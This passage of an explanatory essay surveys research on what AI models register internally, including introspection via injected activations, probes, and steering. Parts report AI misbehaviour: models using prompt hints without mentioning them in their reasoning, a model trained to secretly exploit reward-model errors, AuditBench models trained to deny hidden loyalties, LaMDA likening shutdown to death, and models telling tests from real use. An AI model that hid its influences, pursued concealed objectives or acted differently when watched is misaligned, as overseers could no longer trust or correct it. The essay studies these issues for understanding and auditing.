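The overall decline is clear, but GPT-4 fits the paper's title badly. OpenAI trained it on images as well as text, which may explain why it agreed well with people about sight. But it also agreed with people about taste almost exactly as well as they agree with one another. Images can hardly explain that, so it must have learned about taste mostly from text.

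GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales closely related to vision, and Xu and colleagues suggest that its training on images helped. But the two models differ in other ways, and Marjieh and colleagues found that training on images brought no particular gain for visual judgements.

What the models were asked also matters. In their printed example prompt, Xu and colleagues ask how arousing "human beings think each word is". A model doesn't need senses to predict people's ratings, and having a camera wouldn't guarantee that it predicts them well. The low scores for motor scales may just reflect how rarely people write about what their torsos are doing, which is one explanation Xu and colleagues offer.

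Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, reply that text-only models contain more perceptual structure than their ratings show. They gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of pictures and asked them to imagine seeing each scene. For each caption, they averaged the model's activations while it wrote a continuation, then found the other captions with the most similar averages. They then checked how many of those captions' pictures were also neighbours of the original picture in a network trained only on images. The cue to "see" increased this overlap, and a cue to "hear" increased the overlap with a network trained on sounds.

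For example, without a cue, the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" led the model to write about Thailand, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka. When cued to see, the model wrote about fried rice and omelette, and the neighbours were other dishes. The overlap fell when the researchers removed the sensory words from the continuations. It also fell when they added random visual words to the captions, so the details had to suit the scene.

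These results show that a text model has learned a good deal about how fried rice looks, but not that it perceives any particular plate of rice, despite the paper's title. If two photographs have the same caption, a text-only model receives the same input for both and can't respond to the difference between them. Similarly, people blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to blue, but they can't pick out the ripe tomato by looking.

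### Planting a thought and asking about it

Models also generate descriptions of their own processing. Their training text contains many descriptions of people's thoughts, so a model can produce a plausible description whether or not it has any access to its internal states. To test whether it has access, an experimenter needs to know what the internal state is, and one way to know is to induce a chosen state.

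Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models:

1. He recorded a model's activations when it was about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a pattern that stands for bread.
2. He told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
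3. On some trials he added the pattern to the model's activations while it answered. On control trials he added nothing.
4. Another model graded the answers. A success had to be coherent, say yes, name the concept, and say yes *before* mentioning the word.

The last condition is needed because the bread pattern makes a model talk about bread. A model that noticed itself doing so could infer from its own words that the pattern was present, as an outsider could.

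With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Neither it nor any of the other released models Lindsey tested gave a false alarm in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In most failures, the model simply denied detecting anything. In one, with the pattern for "ocean" in place, it also said that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

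A model might say it detects an injection only because the injection makes it more inclined to say yes. Lindsey checked this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the injections did not make the model say yes more often. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), however, reports that injections in its tests shifted answers towards yes on every question, which fully explained the apparent detection. The check therefore has to be repeated for each model.

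Other researchers have repeated Lindsey's experiment on models whose parameters are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used two of the largest such models and 821 concepts. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts and also tested a model before and after later stages of training. Unlike Lindsey's 20%, the figures below don't require the model to name the concept.

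| Experiment | Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B, best layer | 54% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 32% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B before later training | about 40% | 42% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B as released | 11% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B with refusals suppressed | 64% | 7% |

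Before its later training, Gemma answered yes about equally often with or without an injection, so its reports did not indicate whether there had been one. Macar and colleagues traced a similar change in another model to training on pairs of better and worse answers.

The researchers interpret the last row as evidence that models can detect more than they normally report. Refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and suppressing its effect raised detection sixfold. But false alarms rose too, so the model may only have become more likely to say yes in general. The 64% detection rate and 7% false-alarm rate correspond to a $d'$ of about 1.8. If the released model's true false-alarm rate is one in a thousand, its $d'$ is also about 1.8, and only the criterion changed. If the true rate is one in a hundred, its $d'$ is only about 1.1, and suppression improved sensitivity. We can't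 tell which is right from an observed rate of zero unless there are a great many control trials.

Models are much worse at naming an injected concept than at detecting that there was one. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". The wrong answers were generally common, concrete, pleasant words that had little to do with the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual without registering what it is. When it names the concept correctly, this may be because the injection makes it more likely to produce that word.

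The control questions also give reason for caution about self-reports, because injections evidently make a model say some odd things. At one setting, they led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so there is still an effect to explain.

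Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask whether the models detect an injection itself or just a strange situation. The two always occur together in Lindsey's design, so the researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart.

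Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models can't introspect, but they point out that even perfect performance wouldn't prove that a model represents its own states, because a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large would also pass the test. Lindsey concedes that he did not directly demonstrate such representations. His experiments and the replications do establish that some models' reports depend on an internal change that is not in the text, which a model that only produced plausible text could not detect.

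Smaller models may be unable to report even that their activations have been altered. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guesses. But in the two models he examined most closely, a *probe*, which is a small model trained to read information from activations, detected the changes with 96% and 75% accuracy. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial he could score, yet stated lower confidence when he had altered its activations. Someone who read only the yes-or-no answers would have concluded that the alteration had no effect.

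Ferrara's claim of an "inability of current open-weight models to introspect" is too broad, since several open-weight models detected injections in the other experiments. Most of those models were larger than his, but Macar and colleagues also report that suppressing refusals raised detection in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Ferrara also showed that the ability can be trained. After training on this particular task, a model correctly classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered trials.

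### Hints that models use and do not mention

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning shows which parts of the input mattered, researchers can plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers, keep the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions it. Like Pfungst's removal of a cue, this shows whether the cue affected the answer, but it also lets researchers compare that result with the model's own explanation.

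In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 reasoning models with public parameters, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied with the type of hint, and the models acknowledged hints that appealed to someone else's opinion 53.9% of the time.

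The figures depend a good deal on how cases are classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the range from 40% to 90% is too wide to dismiss.

Models mention hints far more often in their reasoning than in the answer that follows. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 changed answers, probably from much the same data as Young's, and reports that the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then "systematically suppress" it. The gap doesn't establish this, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. The counts are also based on keywords, so they include reasoning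 that mentions a hint without admitting to following it.

A researcher studying perception can ignore the model's explanation when checking whether it registered the hint, because the changed answer shows that it did, even in the 11.8% of cases where the model never mentioned it. Self-reports from Clever Hans's questioners would have been no more reliable, since they would have sincerely denied moving their heads.

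### Whether there is anything it is like

None of these experiments shows whether a model has experiences, and Lindsey says his were not meant to. That question concerns the Umwelt in the experiential sense. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel explained why it is hard to answer from outside.

Nagel says that an animal has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that animal, *for* the animal. He chose bats as his example because he thought hardly anyone would doubt that they have experiences, and because they perceive mainly by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth, but she learns only what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

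Nagel argues that science explains things by moving away from any particular point of view. Lightning, for example, can be described in terms that a creature without eyes could understand. But an experience is tied to the point of view of whoever has it, so moving away from that point of view seems to take us further from what we want to explain. Nagel concludes that we don't yet understand how experience could be physical, not that it is non-physical. He also notes that a description of what a mind does could fit a robot that behaves like a person but experiences nothing.

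Daniel Dennett replied to Nagel in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that we can learn a great deal about a bat's experience from outside. If experiments show that a bat's sonar can't register some difference, then that difference is not part of the bat's experience. Dennett doubts that any further fact about its experience would remain once researchers knew everything the bat registers, ignores, seeks and avoids. Nagel's supporters answer that there is a further fact and that such a list omits it. No experiment on a bat will settle this, because both sides would predict the same results.

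**The mimicry objection.** In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine released conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, including its statement that being turned off would be "exactly like death for me". To assess such claims, the philosophers Andrews and Birch, in *To know if we've created sentient AI*, recommend starting with what scientists have learned about animals. Scientists judge whether an animal is sentient, which means roughly that it can feel, by looking for markers such as tending a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid pain. But a language model has learned from vast amounts of text by people who do feel, so it can produce the markers whether or not it feels anything. Birch and Andrews (2024), in *To Understand AI Sentience, First Understand it in Animals*, call this the "gaming problem". In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch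 points out that the problem doesn't arise with mice, because they haven't studied what humans find persuasive.

Some invented probabilities illustrate this. Suppose we initially give an animal a 10% chance of being sentient. If a sentient animal would show some marker 90% of the time and a non-sentient one 10% of the time, seeing the marker raises the chance to 50%. Suppose we also start at 10% for a language model, but it would show the marker 95% of the time if sentient and 90% if not. Seeing the marker then raises the chance only to about 10.5%. The objection therefore shows that we have learned almost nothing from what the model said, and leaves open whether it feels anything.

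People who think behaviour still counts as evidence can look for markers that a model could not have copied. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed in 2017 that researchers keep an AI system from learning anything about consciousness, then see whether it comes up with the idea by itself. This avoids the objection that the system is only copying, but it would be very hard to do with a model trained on most of the internet.

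Birch has also worked on a test that doesn't rely on asking a model how it feels. According to Scientific American, the test borrows from an experiment that measured how strong an electric shock had to be to make hermit crabs leave their shells. In the new version, a language model plays a text game for points in which some choices are described as painful. A model that gives up points to avoid severe pain but not mild pain distinguishes between the two descriptions. But human writing is full of people making that trade, so the mimicry objection applies to this test too.

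Others argue that what matters is a system's functional organisation, or how it works inside. David Chalmers gave a well-known argument for this in 1995. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so her behaviour never changes. If her experience faded, she would still sincerely describe bright colours that she could hardly see any more, with nothing wrong in her reasoning. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that the right organisation is enough for experience, whatever the material. Evers, in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, objects that Birch and Andrews don't properly address whether the change from carbon to silicon matters, the question Chalmers's argument is meant to answer.

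Even if the argument works, it covers only systems organised like a brain in fine detail. A language model that produces the same words as a person may still be organised differently, as Block's lookup table shows. Birch therefore wants researchers to look for markers in a model's computations rather than in its behaviour.

These views are all compatible with what the earlier experiments establish about discrimination. Nagel says that bats use sonar to make precise discriminations of distance, size, shape, motion and texture, and denies only that this tells us what sonar is like for the bat. Dennett thinks such facts are most of the answer. The mimicry objection doesn't challenge these facts, because a mimic still needs the information to make the discriminations. A model can claim to see the small print on a label without receiving any image, but it can't reliably read out a random serial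 number from the label unless it receives the digits.

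## Comparing outputs with internal evidence in neural networks

A physiologist who wants to know what a bee senses can record from its nerves, remove an antenna or stimulate a cell directly. Researchers with access to a neural network's parameters can similarly record its internal activity, remove parts of it or alter its activity directly, and they can reverse these changes afterwards. These methods can help show whether an agent that treats two inputs alike failed to detect the difference or detected it but didn't use it.

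### Reading, removing and changing

To read information from a network, researchers record its activations for many inputs and train a probe to predict some fact about each input, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. A *linear* probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the activations and answers yes if the sum is above a threshold. If it is right about new photographs, that fact can be decoded from those activations. The network may still make no use of it. (A photograph's pixels also carry the information that it contains a dog, and a powerful enough probe would find it there, but nobody would say that the pixels have recognised a dog.)

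*Ablation* means removing part of a network, for example by setting its activations to zero, and seeing what changes. If the network stops answering correctly, its answers depended on that part. But removing almost any part can disrupt a network, because later layers then receive activations unlike any they received in training. Careful researchers therefore compare the result with removing randomly chosen parts of the same size, and check that this reduces accuracy less.

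Researchers can also change a network's activations while leaving the input alone, a method often called *steering*. If replacing the pattern for "cat" with the pattern for "dog" changes the network's answer from "miaows" to "barks", the edit must have caused the change. This is usually stronger evidence than decoding or ablation, because the new answer has to match the edit. However, a very large edit can force almost any output, so researchers try to keep their edits about as large as the normal variation in the network's activations.

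### Models that answer worse than their encoders allow

A typical vision-language model consists of an *encoder* that turns an image into activations, a language model that receives them along with the question, and a small network that connects the two. When the whole model fails a simple visual test, an outside observer can't tell which part caused the failure. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared whole models with their own encoders on six tasks.

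In three of the tasks, the model is given one marked point in the first image and four in the second, labelled A to D, and has to choose the one that matches the point in the first image. To test the encoder alone, the researchers took its activations at all five points and picked the candidate whose activations were most similar to those at the first point. To compare distances, they trained a small network to estimate depth from the encoder's activations. The results below are for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, which the researchers paired with the language model Vicuna.

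| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in another photograph of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Find the same part of a similar object, such as another animal's left leg | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Find the part with the same function, such as a handle | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which of two objects is nearer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
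| Say which of two pictures matches the style of a third | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the odd one out among three or four images | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The activations of the model's encoder are enough to find the right point more than 80% of the time, but an observer who saw only the model's 17% score would probably conclude that it can't tell which points match. The model chose each letter about as often with the images as without them, so its answers seem to have come largely from a bias towards certain letters. Such a bias can push the score below chance if the letters the model chooses most often are correct less often than the others.

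The drop in score from encoder to whole model was largest for DINOv2. Averaged over four encoders, the drop was 45.5 percentage points for matching points in a scene and 21.7 for judging distance. Another of the encoders, SigLIP, scored only 24.8% on matching parts by function, so in that case the language model had no useful information to lose.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information is lost. Their comparison of points mostly worked as well on the activations inside the language model as it had before, though for some tasks it got worse in the last layer. Adding a prompt optimised on 1,000 examples hardly improved the answers. On most tasks, retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the connecting network. They conclude that the language model fails to use visual information it has received.

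However, the comparison favours the encoder. The researchers gave it the coordinates of the points and a rule for comparing them, while the whole model had to find the marks, read the letters and interpret the question. The encoder's score therefore measures what someone who already knew where to look could extract.

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) removes this advantage with a probe that reads only the activations from which the model produces its answer. One test uses meaningless squiggles. The first image contains four, one of them labelled, and the second contains the same four in new positions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, found the labelled squiggle in the second image 41% of the time. A readout given the locations scored 100%, but matching squiggles were identical pixel for pixel, so that score reflects the input and is almost no evidence about the model. Zhang's probe scored 64%. Its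 lead over the model's answers was still 21 points after Zhang corrected them for the model's preference for certain letters.

The model doesn't seem to use the answer that the probe finds. When Zhang deleted the part of the activations that the probe relied on, or made it two or four times as strong, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. These edits covered only one layer, so the network may carry the same information elsewhere, but the result shows that a successful probe may imply little about behaviour.

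The same model failed for a different reason when it had to match parts of different objects, such as two animals' legs. It was right 43.8% of the time, and the probe did no better. A readout given the locations scored about 60%. The information was present in the activations for the images, but little of it reached the point where the model produces its answer. Scores of 41% and 44% alone would give an observer no reason to suspect that the two failures had different causes.

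Zhang also identified the *attention heads* that compare the two images. Attention heads let the network use its activations for earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Blocking 32 of these heads from connecting the second image to the first cut accuracy on the squiggles by 15.2 points, to about the level of guessing. Removing random sets of heads reduced accuracy less. Zhang then retrained only these heads, which contain 0.02% of the parameters, and accuracy at matching parts of different objects rose by 25 to 28 points. This is good evidence that the heads matter for the task, since there would be little reason to expect such a gain from retraining so few parameters if they had been chosen without regard to their role.

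Researchers disagree about which visual details get lost. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models do best when they can name what they have to match. Zhang found nearly the same gap between probe and answer scores for squiggles as for shapes with familiar names, because names raised both scores by about the same amount.

Other studies suggest that a language model can improve on the visual information it receives, as well as lose it. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disrupted the visual processing of three models and found that the language model could largely make up for it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the information needed to outline objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. An encoder's score therefore doesn't set a fixed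 upper limit on what the whole model can do.

### The Othello board

Correct outputs can also fit several explanations of how a network produces them. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, and it learned to produce legal ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two possible explanations. The network might rely on superficial statistics about which moves tend to follow which, or it might keep track of the board, which it is never shown.

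Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained probes to read the colour of the disc on each square from the network's activations. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear probes recovered the board accurately. The researchers then edited the activations to match a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

Linear probes failed because they were looking for the wrong thing. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well if they look for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so what matters each time is whose disc is on a square. Write $m = 1$ if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and $m = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Write $t = 1$ on black's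 turn and $t = -1$ on white's. The disc is black when

$$m \times t = 1.$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can detect whether they are equal. The expression $am + bt + c$ would have to be positive for the pairs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and negative for $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Adding the two positive sums gives $2c > 0$, but adding the two negative ones gives $2c < 0$, which is a contradiction.

Von Uexküll's warning about the human point of view also applies when researchers look inside a network. People watching a game see black and white discs, and a researcher who tried only linear probes for those colours could have concluded that the network had no clear record of the board.

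*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the state of an Othello board even from a network with a single layer. This is a reason to be careful with the term "world model", because part of the board state is easy to get from the input. Discs never leave the board, so the occupied squares are the four starting squares plus every square played since. A probe could learn which squares are occupied from a record of past moves alone.

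The edits are therefore better evidence than the probes that the network uses its representation of the board. They could have failed, so the charge of circularity is weak here. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that the board representation "causally determines the model's outputs". "Influences" would be safer, since changing a representation doesn't rule out other influences on the moves. Vafa and colleagues' later tests on Othello suggest that a network may represent the board without relying on that representation for everything.

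### Whether the probe does the work

A probe is trained on examples, so it may learn to compute the answer from other information in the activations. A common check, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, is to give every word a random label and test how well the same kind of probe learns those labels. If it learns them well, it is probably powerful enough to succeed whatever the network has learned.

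In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a language model on 500,000 short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program followed five examples showing the grid before and after the program ran, but the training text never showed the robot's position in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

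The researchers then trained probes to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was ahead, using the model's activations as it wrote each instruction. The probes did fairly well. But the activations might contain only a list of the instructions so far, in which case the probes themselves could have learned to run the program.

To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. One version swapped left and right turns, and the other changed all five instructions so that, for example, "turn right" moved the robot forward. They kept the programs and activations the same, worked out where the robot would go under the new meanings, and trained new probes to read this from the activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should be able to learn one set of meanings as easily as another. The table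 gives the average accuracy over the three facts.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe was most accurate with the original meanings, which suggests that the model had computed something about the robot's actual position. But the probes kept most of their accuracy when the meanings changed, especially the largest one. Reporting only the 82.3% accuracy would therefore have overstated what the model had computed, because the probe itself did much of the work.

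The last column also makes the case look somewhat stronger than it is. Two of the original instructions pick up or put down a marker and leave the robot where it is. Under the changed meanings, they turn the robot, so a probe has more to track even if it starts from a perfect list. Swapping left and right is a fairer test, because the new path is mostly a mirror image of the old one and about as hard to follow. The swap lowered accuracy by only 1.7 to 5.9 points. However, a probe could also find the mirror image fairly easily from a record of the true path, so we would expect a small drop even if the model had such a record.

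### Which contents a model can report

A model's answers also leave open which of its internal contents it could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word, they looked for a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later on. They did this by computing how a small change at one layer affects the final layer:

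$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand varied texts, so a pattern that leads to a word in only one unusual context contributes little. The *J-space*, the space of activations that a few of these patterns can combine to form, accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

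When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the model's internal pattern for "soccer" was strong just before it answered. After they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers also split patterns like those Lindsey injected in his introspection experiments into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6–7% of each pattern's variation. When the researchers swapped the inside parts of two concepts, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside parts, scaled to the same strength. The effect of swapping the outside parts disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

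Part of this result follows from the method, because the researchers chose the patterns for their effect on the model's words. Experiments with tasks that don't involve naming anything are more informative. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Answer before the exchange | Answer after the exchange |
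|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

For eight passages, the model must have registered the language to continue the text, but the continuation didn't rely on the part of its activations that determined which language it named.

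Another experiment used passages broken into lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued a passage, it broke lines in about the right place, but no number for the line length appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-space at 20 places in the prompt. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines.

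These results suggest caution in relying on what models say about themselves. A model that correctly reports a line's length may produce that number only when asked, and may not use it to decide where to break lines. Asking a model about a feature is therefore a different test from giving it a task that depends on the feature, and a model could pass one and fail the other.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so the model may also be able to report some contents outside the J-space. The experiment on language used 8 passages, and the one on line length used 11. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude without its parameters, although *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

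### Investigators with different access

If internal evidence reveals things that can't be determined from outputs, investigators who have it should find more. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested this on a model with a hidden objective. They taught the model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model came to do whatever it believed reward models favoured, including things it had never been rewarded for.

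Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and did not find it.

This is what one would expect, but four teams are far too few to show how much internal access helps. If access made no difference and one of the four teams failed, it would be the team without access a quarter of the time. The true success rate for teams with access could also be well below 100%. Even if it were 50%, all three would succeed one time in eight. All four teams also studied the same model with the same objective, and some may have been better investigators.

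The three successful teams had both the model's parameters and its training data, while the fourth had neither. Searching a model's training data can reveal what its developers taught it without any analysis of its activations. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that when AI agents played the same auditing game, tools for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to winning.

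*AuditBench* (2026) makes a larger comparison, using 56 models that were trained to deny their hidden behaviours. Each model has one of 14 such behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools and did best with black-box tools, in which another model writes many varied prompts for the model under investigation. According to Anthropic's summary, which covers 13 sets of tools, tools for examining a model's internals helped mainly with the easier models.

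The *AuditBench* summary reports that tools which revealed accurate evidence on their own often failed to improve the agent's investigation. The agent sometimes underused a tool, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. *AuditBench* therefore measures what one investigator could do with the tools it had, and its results don't show that the outputs contained more information than the activations. The tools might rank differently with a better investigator.

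Models were also much easier to investigate when the developers had implanted the behaviour using invented documents rather than example conversations. The choice of hidden behaviours probably matters too, because varied prompts are a good way to find a behaviour that appears in many conversations but are much less likely to find one that only a particular password triggers.

### When several explanations fit the same network

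Even complete access to a network may not lead to a single explanation of it. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks and looked for *circuits*, parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. They found many circuits that did so perfectly. For any one circuit, they also found several valid accounts of what its units compute.

A network with two hidden units shows how this can happen. It has to say whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Let $A$ and $B$ be 1 for an input that is on and 0 for one that is off, and let

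$$h_1 = \max(0,\ A + B), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ A + B - 1).$$

The network outputs yes when $h_1 - 2h_2$ is greater than one half. One explanation is that $h_1$ detects whether at least one input is on and $h_2$ detects whether both are, so the network outputs yes when exactly one input is on. Another is that $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on and $h_2$ cancels the count when it reaches two. Both explanations fit every activation. If a researcher changes $h_1$ from 1 to 2 while only one input is on, the output is still yes, as expected under both explanations. People could therefore still disagree about whether the network counts.

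The network responds to $A$ and to $B$ under both explanations, so that conclusion is not in doubt. It is often all that a study of perception needs to establish.

Edits to larger networks can mislead in other ways. Zhang cites studies showing that an edit can activate pathways that normally do nothing, or put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Such an edit changes the network's behaviour but may not reveal how the network normally works.

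John Krakauer and colleagues argue in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that researchers have to study behaviour carefully before they can understand the mechanism behind it. Recording from neurons or switching them off can show which ones an action depends on. But researchers need a good account of what the animal is doing and what problem its behaviour solves before they can say what those neurons contribute.

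An experiment on a computer chip shows the danger of skipping this step. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Körding simulated a chip from an early games machine and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential to Donkey Kong but not to the other games they tried. A transistor does a simple job that isn't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call these Donkey Kong transistors. Ablation correctly showed that the game depended on them, but someone who didn't know how the chip works could easily have misunderstood why.

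The Othello studies support Krakauer and colleagues' argument. The network has to predict moves for each player in turn, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful to it than black and white, as anyone who thinks about its task will notice. But internal evidence can also correct an account based on behaviour. Only swapping numbers inside Claude gave reason to doubt that it used the same count to break its lines and to report their length. Someone who watched it do both correctly would naturally assume a single count.

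## How the test situation distorts conclusions about AI systems

Researchers nearly always study a model's outputs and activations in a test, but they usually want to know how the model behaves in ordinary use. If the model can't tell a test from ordinary use, it will respond to a test question as it would to the same question from a customer. If it can, it may respond differently to the customer, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal that response.

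A model has *evaluation awareness* when it registers that someone is testing it, whether or not it says so. It may still behave as usual, just as the snail may feel every tap of the stick and crawl on.

### How well models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models distinguish evaluations from real use. The researchers gave 12 models transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real interactions, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a test suite. A transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to a test. They then calculated the AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen real interaction, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

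Li and colleagues report that Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise test transcripts in 2025, using nine models and 1,000 transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. In the newer experiment, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, an AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.7. An unbiased observer with that sensitivity would classify about 81% of transcripts correctly if half were tests.

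Some of this success at telling tests from real interactions may come from cues that have little to do with testing. Chats made up 76% of the evaluations but only 56% of the real interactions, so a model that called every chat a test and everything else real would have an AUROC of 0.60. The writing style of the AI system in the transcript also affected the answers. Every model that judged a set of real interactions found those with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. The identity of the system in the transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none.

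Li and colleagues treat how well models recognise tests when asked as an upper bound on how well they do so unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it otherwise. They concede that this assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. A model that does well when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it works. The questioned model also judges a finished transcript, whereas a model in the middle of a test has seen only the beginning.

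### Stated and internal awareness

Developers publish reports called system cards about the testing of their models, and some of Anthropic's compare what a model writes with what its activations suggest. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines *unverbalised* awareness as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but doesn't cause the model to acknowledge it in words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for single turns in Anthropic's tests of behaviour:

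| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signal | 9.4% |
| Internal signal only | 6.5% |
| Statement only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

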